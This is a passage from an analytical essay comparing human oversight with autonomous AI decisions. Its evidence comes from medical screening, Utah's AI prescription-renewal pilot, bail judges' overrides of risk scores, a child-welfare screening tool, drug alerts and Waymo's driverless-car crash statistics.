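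The women also had more protection than a fully autonomous system would give them. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the researchers applied both strategies to the same women's scans, so people also looked at the scans the software had cleared. This is a sensible way to start, and it is efficient because each scan serves as its own comparison. The researchers say that a clinic that drops the human reader should also check image quality automatically and keep monitoring the software's performance.

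### Eye screening and chest X-rays

Software already decides alone in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In the main trial of one system, IDx-DR, 900 people with diabetes were screened without a specialist checking the software's answers on the spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the software correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator.

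The trial compared the software with a reference diagnosis. It had no arm in which a doctor used the software, and it didn't follow anyone to see whether they kept their sight. How much those percentages matter also depends on what would happen without the software, which for many people with diabetes may be no eye test at all.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. If the software tests all of them at their ordinary clinic, it catches 87 cases and also sends 84 healthy people to a specialist. A specialist who never makes a mistake, but whom only half the patients visit, catches 50. The software finds far more cases even though it is less accurate. But it only makes referrals, and if half the people it refers never go, only about 44 of the sick patients reach treatment, slightly fewer than the specialist's 50. So a study of autonomous screening should count how many people get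 tested and treated, as well as how many results are correct.

Chest X-rays offer a similar opportunity because many of them are normal. The software can issue a report by itself when it detects nothing wrong and pass all other X-rays to a radiologist. This is bounded autonomy, and the hospital can adjust the threshold that sets the boundary. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of such systems, finds that they handled an average of 42.3 per cent of X-rays by themselves. The share ranged from 15 to 99.8 per cent across studies, mostly because some used unusual groups of patients. In one recent study of more than half a million X-rays, the share was 54.8 per cent.

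The review reports that the software had an average sensitivity of 97.8 per cent, meaning that it flagged nearly all the abnormal X-rays. It gives a range of 53.6 to 95.5 per cent for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. The comparison is unfair, because software that flags anything doubtful will have a high sensitivity even if its judgement is poor.

 

If 200 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, software performing at the average rates clears about 423, including 4 abnormal ones, and passes on the other 577, of which 381 are normal. A radiologist who raised doubts about nearly half of all healthy patients would be of little use, but that rate is acceptable for initial screening because someone more discerning reads those X-rays next. The 4 misses are serious if they include something like an early lung cancer, which needs prompt attention, but not if they are all findings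 like old healed rib fractures.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and plans to let software make a treatment decision. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, it escalates some cases automatically, and doctors review its output for the first 250 patients.

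The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs, and that the system confirms the patient's identity, checks for reasons the drug might be unsafe and sends uncertain cases to a clinician. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that the state has promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if the company keeps to its contract.

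These limits are sensible, but 250 patients is a small test. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, even 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. The test also averages little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that a doctor disputed but that software acting alone would have issued.

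We can't tell how many of those would have been mistakes, because the doctor may have been wrong or may only have wanted a blood test first. The doctors also work for Doctronic, and the state's AI office has started an independent review. The pilot hadn't yet tested autonomy when these results came out, because a doctor was still checking each renewal. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that there were "still humans in the loop".

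The doctors' agreement also means less if they relied on the same incomplete information as the software, such as a patient's account that leaves out another medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health records for renewals. It compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians nationwide ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is a fair way to judge whether the pilot is worse than normal care, but access to the records would also make the doctors' checks more independent.

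Physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah had no chance to check the plan and say the programme blindsided them, as Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports.

Doctors who see one case at a time may also fail to notice that a program performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Staff were free to ignore the alerts, but that did not help the patients whose sepsis the model missed. So a hospital needs someone to audit the program's results across many patients, whether or not a doctor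 approves each result.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who rely on automation would get worse at working without it. The best-known clinical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

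AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which the AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in the first and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the second. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured how many patients later got cancer.

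Budzyń and others (2025) compared examinations done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop is probably not due to chance alone, but the study design is weak. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. For example, if doctors used the AI for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded. Three months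 is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and others, calls that study a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence on lost skill and found only the Polish study, so it would be unwise to be confident that AI does or does not erode doctors' skills. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how both groups perform without it.

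Even if the loss is real, it may be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. A hospital then finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the AI in more than 40 per cent of examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide. But the loss would still weaken one argument for augmented intelligence, that the doctor can take over when the machine fails. Full autonomy wouldn't solve that problem, since it would give the doctor no practice at all.

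### The missing comparison

These studies compare very different things:

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Radiologists with AI against radiologists alone | Cancers found, false alarms, interval cancers |
| Córdoba | AI clearing some scans against two radiologists reading all | Cancers found, recalls |
| IDx-DR | AI alone against a reference diagnosis | Correct answers |
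| Utah, first five months | AI against the doctors checking it | Agreement |
| Budzyń and others | Doctors without AI, before and after its arrival | Adenomas found |

None of these studies compares AI alone with a doctor using the same AI and then follows the patients to see which group did better. MASAI comes closest on outcomes and Córdoba on autonomy, but we can't subtract one result from the other. Even without AI, the Spanish clinics called back more than twice as many women as the Swedish ones, so the two programmes were working to different standards.

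Running the Córdoba study for longer can't answer the question either, because the study applies both strategies to each woman, so her outcome can't be attributed to one or the other. The researchers would have to assign different women to each strategy.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models 10,000 hypothetical women over 50 years under three arrangements: two radiologists, one radiologist paired with AI, and AI making the first reading alone. Such a model is useful for working out which facts matter most, but it can't measure how many cancers a radiologist would have caught after the software missed them, because researchers have to supply that number.

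A real trial could start with the scans that both programmes treated as low-risk, randomly assigning women with scores of 1 to 7 to one radiologist or to none and counting the interval cancers in each group. It would have to be large. MASAI's planners calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers, and cancers should be rarer among women with low scores. A trial that counted deaths would need even more women and many more years, and hospitals would probably have replaced the software before it ended.

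## Records of human overrides in courts, child protection and hospitals

Until someone runs a trial like that, the nearest substitute is the records of institutions that give professionals a machine's advice and let them reject it. A bail judge or hospital doctor may make thousands of these decisions over several years, and the computer stores both the recommendation and what the person did. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, these professionals were making decisions that affected real people's liberty or health, and they had plenty of time to get used to the machine.

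Overrides reduce errors only if most of them are right, and to find that out we need to know what would have happened otherwise.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a judge jails a man before his trial even though his risk score is low enough for release. The judge was right if the man would have missed his court date, but we can't find that out because he is in jail. If the judge instead releases a man whose score is high enough for jail, we can see how he behaves. We can therefore directly check only the overrides that release people.

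*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended, and it recommended jail for about 16 per cent of them. The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 54 per cent of those for jail and 12 per cent of those for release. For every 1,000 cases, they released roughly 86 defendants recommended for jail and jailed roughly 101 recommended for release.

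The solution depends on the court's rota. Defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so judges working similar shifts see similar defendants, almost as if someone had assigned them at random. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a judge who releases, say, 85 per cent of defendants, and find the score cut-off at which the algorithm would also release 85 per cent. This avoids calling a judge unskilled just because she is more lenient than the algorithm's designers.
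2. The court's records show how often the people she released got into trouble. They don't show this for everyone below the cut-off, because judges jailed some of them.
3. Compare all 62 judges on defendants below the cut-off. Some judges released nearly all of them and others far fewer. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, and extend the line to 100 per cent. That point estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cut-off went free.
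4. Compare this estimate with the judge's actual rate.

Without the near-random assignment, the same records would only narrow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to between 0 and 98 per cent.

### Bail judges against a risk score

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher under the judges. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same figures.

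A more surprising estimate is that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all of them. It also implies, oddly, that the judges jailed the safer defendants. About 15.9 per cent of the people they released got into trouble, but the estimated rate if all defendants had been released is 14.7 per cent. For both figures to be true, only about 9 per cent of the people in jail would have got into trouble if released. That is possible, but the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky.

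The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It holds when the researchers extend the lines less far, and when they weight serious crimes more heavily than missed court dates. Judges may care about other things, such as whether a defendant has children, but the law in this city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

These judges were also badly placed to improve on the score. They usually decided before the hearing, from a short report containing the score and a few facts the score didn't use, and the hearing typically took less than five minutes. The results are good evidence against this kind of check, but weaker evidence about judges who have time to question a defendant and hear from both lawyers.

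The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and treated the information it used, such as the criminal record, in much the same way. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither predicts much. They were less deterred by the warning signs that court staff had noted, which do predict trouble. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

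Extra information doesn't by itself justify an override, because it can be irrelevant. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the "better" group includes every judge with less than a 90 per cent estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm, and some of them probably did do worse. Years of experience, party and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

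Judges' performance was fairly consistent between the first and second halves of their cases, so there are some differences in skill. But the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify its best judges and let only them override the score.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if it followed official advice.

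Elections seem to make judges override algorithms less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A lower override rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges trust the algorithm more.

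### A faulty score at a child-abuse hotline

The most encouraging record of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports possible neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The county investigates the riskiest reports by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override this.

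For a time, some of these scores were wrong because database queries were returning zeros for parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. The accident was a rare opportunity, because no ethics committee would allow an experiment that deliberately gave screeners false scores for real children.

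The screeners often made the right correction. When the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. They went along with 66 per cent of all the default investigations, but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had triggered. Their decisions had moved closer to the true scores after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

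De-Arteaga and colleagues measure these corrections against the score the tool would have given without the fault, which doesn't show what happened to the child. There is also some evidence from outcomes. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The investigators who visit the families don't see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool.

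The screeners could do this because they had the caller's account and could look up the correct records themselves. In the theory's terms, they didn't share the machine's bad data. They had also learned to read those records before there was a score. Newer screeners may never learn to, as Bainbridge would have warned. The screeners corrected many individual cases but don't seem to have discovered the fault behind the errors, so the county, like the hospitals with the sepsis model, also needed someone to audit the tool itself.

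### Did the screeners reduce racial disparities?

The same tool started a dispute about race. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others reported that the screeners had reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced by itself. The county then sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work and got these investigation rates:

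| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

After the correction, Stapleton and colleagues kept their conclusion about the gap but withdrew any claim about whether the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners using it. The tool was more accurate in the first analysis, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but the screeners were more accurate in the second, by 50.4 to 48.4. Since cleaning the data can reverse a result, we should be wary of small differences in any study of override records.

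Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-alone comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide. They compare nearly 80,000 reports from before and after it arrived. Before, the county was 10.9 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in how often children were removed from their homes, though the evidence for that is weaker. (Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool.)

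Both sides can be right, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compare people working with the machine to people alone, while Stapleton and colleagues compare them to the machine alone.

The second comparison has a flaw that the bail study avoided. Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 58 per cent of children, considerably more than the screeners did, and the size of the gap depends on the cut-off. If only the 26 per cent of children the tool rated as highest risk had been investigated, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still wider than the screeners' gap, so the flaw probably doesn't overturn the conclusion.

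The tool narrowed the gap most where it was hardest to override, which is more awkward for supporters of human discretion. For the highest-risk reports, most of which go to investigation by default, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. It stayed down for these reports even though the gap across all reports later widened again.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make children safer, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for missed cases, in which the county declined to investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of reports involving white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of those involving Black children. Other changes over the same years may explain these results, but a randomised experiment elsewhere had similar ones. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave screeners the score for some reports but not others.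 Racial disparities fell among low-risk children and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so did the number of children going to hospital with injuries.

Only 4 per cent of the children in that experiment were Black, while about half the reports in Allegheny County involved Black children. Eiermann warns in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most research of this kind covers a single jurisdiction and may not apply elsewhere.

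### Drug alerts

Hospital staff override machines far more often than judges do, usually with one click. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. Karen Nanji and others (2014) studied about 157,000 of these alerts in outpatient care. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers who read a sample of the patients' charts judged 53 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

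The average hides an enormous difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that tracked only override rates would conclude that doctors handled allergy and kidney alerts equally well. Doctors probably handle allergy alerts better because they can get information that the alert system lacks. An allergy alert may rest on an old note about an upset stomach, and the doctor can ask the patient what happened. A kidney alert rests on a blood test that the doctor may not have looked at, so dismissing it usually means ignoring useful information.

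Bad overrides can do a lot of harm even when they are a minority. In a 2018 study of intensive care by Adrian Wong and others, 82 per cent of overrides were appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed about 3 in every 100 appropriate overrides and 16 or 17 in every 100 inappropriate ones. By those figures, the inappropriate 18 per cent accounted for more than half of these injuries.

Jessica Ancker and others (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be harder to treat, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

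In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), Robert Wachter describes how a doctor at a San Francisco hospital accidentally ordered 38½ antibiotic tablets in 2013 for a teenager who needed one. The software warned her and then a pharmacist about the overdose. Either could have recognised the error, but both dismissed the alert, which looked much like the ones they dismissed every day. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse could also have recognised the error but gave them to the boy, who had a seizure and survived.

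Hospitals should probably switch off the alerts that are almost always wrong, so that staff take more notice of the rest. But this moves the decision from the doctor to whoever sets the threshold, and no doctor will see the few correct warnings that are lost.

### Learning from the wrong cases

People can't improve their overrides if they never learn the results. In Allegheny County, screeners don't learn what happened to the families they sent for investigation or to those they didn't. A bail judge can learn only from the defendants she released.

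The feedback judges do get can make their decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case offered almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points, mainly because they released fewer defendants the algorithm considered low-risk. There was no detectable drop in misconduct among those they released. The weaker judges accounted for this reaction, as the better ones hardly changed their decisions.

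Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble. On its own, this could backfire, because judges would hear only about failures that followed a release, which might encourage them to jail more people. A court could also show judges how similar defendants fared under more lenient colleagues, the comparison the researchers used to evaluate judges' overrides.

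## Safety records of driverless cars, driver assistance and automatic aircraft recovery

Court records can't show directly what would happen if an algorithm decided alone, because a judge made the final decision in every case. Roads offer a closer comparison because, in several American cities, driverless cars share the streets with cars driven by people and cars that steer themselves while a driver watches.

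Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5, but this section mainly concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary, which puts the human on the loop. At Level 4 the car needs no driver, but only within set limits, such as certain districts or weather, so this is bounded autonomy. The best-documented Level 4 cars are the robotaxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

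### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
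| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures count every crash, regardless of fault. They imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of about 82 per cent. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent. The top row is based on only three crashes, where 58 were expected, so its interval is wider, at about 85 to 99 per cent. These differences are too large to be due to chance, though a poor benchmark might explain them.

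Simpson and Müller's test is whether a machine makes some people less safe in order to protect others. Waymo's figures show no such trade-off, at least among the groups the company counts. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo builds its benchmark in three steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways.
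2. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city.
3. For crashes with any injury, it adds an estimate of those that police never heard about, which a federal study puts at 32 per cent.

The third step makes human drivers look worse, but Waymo keeps most of its advantage without it. The human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers may do slightly worse on those than the table shows.

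The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged 78 per cent of the incidents, across all companies, too minor to report to the police. Waymo's rate of the remaining crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

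The two studies agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes, but not on how often anyone crashes:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own count, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The IIHS found a much lower crash rate for human drivers, probably because it did not correct for unreported crashes and averaged over whole urban areas. It also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, partly because it left out those that seemed too minor to report. If we deliberately bias the comparison against Waymo by using its own higher rate for its cars and the IIHS's lower rate for human drivers, the rate for Waymo's cars is still 55 per cent lower.

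Teoh and colleagues' method is less clearly conservative than they suggest. Police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes they judged unreportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 68 per cent of the reportable ones. That is about 180 crashes in all, more than the 159 they counted as reportable or doubtful. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, police were involved in about 82 of them, not 64, and Waymo's advantage would be about 60 per cent. However, police may be more likely to get involved when a robotaxi is stranded than when an ordinary car is dented.

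The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, where inconsistent police reporting may be distorting the comparison (Streetsblog USA, 2026). In Austin it had 3 per cent more, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

Neither study is fully independent of Waymo. The IIHS chose its own method but had to use the company's mileage figures and crash reports. A company's description of a crash can influence whoever reads it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a language model read crash descriptions from many companies and was told to judge who hit whom from the points of contact alone. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they were reading the same kind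 of text. A company would find it harder to conceal an injury or a deployed airbag, which it must report by law.

Time of day is another possible source of error, and a benchmark that ignores it is probably unfair to Waymo. Human crash rates rise sharply between midnight and 4 a.m. People do only about 1.5 per cent of their driving in those hours, while robotaxis do about four times that share. Two peer-reviewed Waymo studies, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, address this problem and the lack of local benchmarks for fatal crashes. According to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, the time-of-day study matched 127 million driverless miles with human driving by place, day and hour, and found 359 fewer injury crashes. More than half of the difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

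Weather and road type limit the conclusion more. None of these cities gets much snow, so we can't assume the cars would do as well in a Minnesota winter. The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones.

### Empty cars, new cars and remote staff

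Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS's reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimates the effect of this from the more severe crashes of all companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

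This is a good reason not to take the injury figures at face value. But it doesn't explain why crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. An empty car is also a real benefit if the trip would otherwise have put a driver at risk, though the benefit is smaller if robotaxis add traffic.

Another objection is that the average human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think that comparing new cars with many sensors to the average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But braking for the car ahead does little to prevent crashes at intersections, which account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared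 Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92 per cent fewer than cars of all ages.

The objection about drunk drivers is harder to dismiss. Teoh and colleagues accept that their benchmark measures how people drive, rather than how well a sober and attentive person could, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if they replace average drivers, but it is too easy a test for a careful driver choosing how to get home. Researchers can't simply correct the benchmark for drunk driving, because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

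When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can request information from remote staff. Nobody watches or approves each of its actions, so it still counts as bounded autonomy. But the safety record reflects the cars and the staff together, and these figures can't show how much worse the cars would do if nobody answered. The federal data don't show this either, because they use the same code for a person who steers a car remotely and one who only advises it.

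### What the averages leave out

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues counted 15 reportable two-vehicle rear-end collisions, and in 13 of them the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Jang found the same pattern across companies. For every 100 fairly severe rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit the other vehicle, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

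The IIHS found that Waymo's robotaxis were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than human drivers, although the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. If the robotaxis were causing other people's mistakes by braking abruptly, we would expect them to be hit more often. Some may still brake badly, but their caution doesn't appear to be causing other people to crash.

An average can also hide a fault that every car shares. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after some had driven into gates and chains, and in December it issued another recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Faulty software may repeat such a mistake all over the country, unlike a single bad driver. The company can also correct the fault in every car with one update, which nobody can do with human drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an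 investigation in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Such incidents don't overturn the statistics, but companies shouldn't use the statistics to excuse them. Phil Koopman, a car-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in Infobae's report that companies can use summary figures as publicity to play down unusual failures. Waymo's record also doesn't show that its competitors are safe. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and other companies publish little or no mileage data for calculating a crash rate.

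### How many miles would prove that fewer people die?

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to measure, because they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, addresses this problem with the rule that Lijo applies to audited cases, using miles instead of cases. A fleet that causes r deaths per mile has a chance of about e^(−rm) of driving m miles without one, and this falls to 5 per cent when rm is about 3.0. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet must drive 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher.

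Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million to the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and should have passed 275 million in July. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car hit and killed the rider, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but a fair comparison with human drivers has to count this death, because their figures also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

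Each fatal crash raises the number of miles required. The human rate we choose also matters. Awan reports that drivers on the streets of Memphis are 8.4 times as likely per mile to be in a fatal crash as those in Boston, and that surface streets have 2.3 times the rate of freeways. In the IIHS data, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city streets, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (A two-car crash with one death counts twice in this figure, which makes it the fairer one for a fleet whose cars are usually half of a collision.) The same method gives:

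| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo would pass easily at the higher human rate but fail at the lower. With two, it would fail at both, though only narrowly at the higher. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, which seems right for now.

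Even a pass would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace, though its fleet is growing, and by then its software would have little in common with the version it started with. Waymo already combines miles driven by many software versions.

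Researchers therefore use serious injuries as a substitute. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are nearly ten times as common in Waymo's human benchmark as fatal crashes are in the IIHS data, so researchers can get an answer much sooner. The substitute would be misleading only if driverless cars were good at avoiding serious injuries but unusually prone to rare disasters. That seems unlikely for ordinary collisions but is harder to rule out for a software fault that affects thousands of cars on the same day.

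### Cars that a driver has to watch

Supervised automation has a much less impressive record. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems and found no convincing evidence that the systems prevented crashes. The same year the IIHS tested how well 14 such systems keep drivers attentive, and rated 11 poor, one acceptable and none good.

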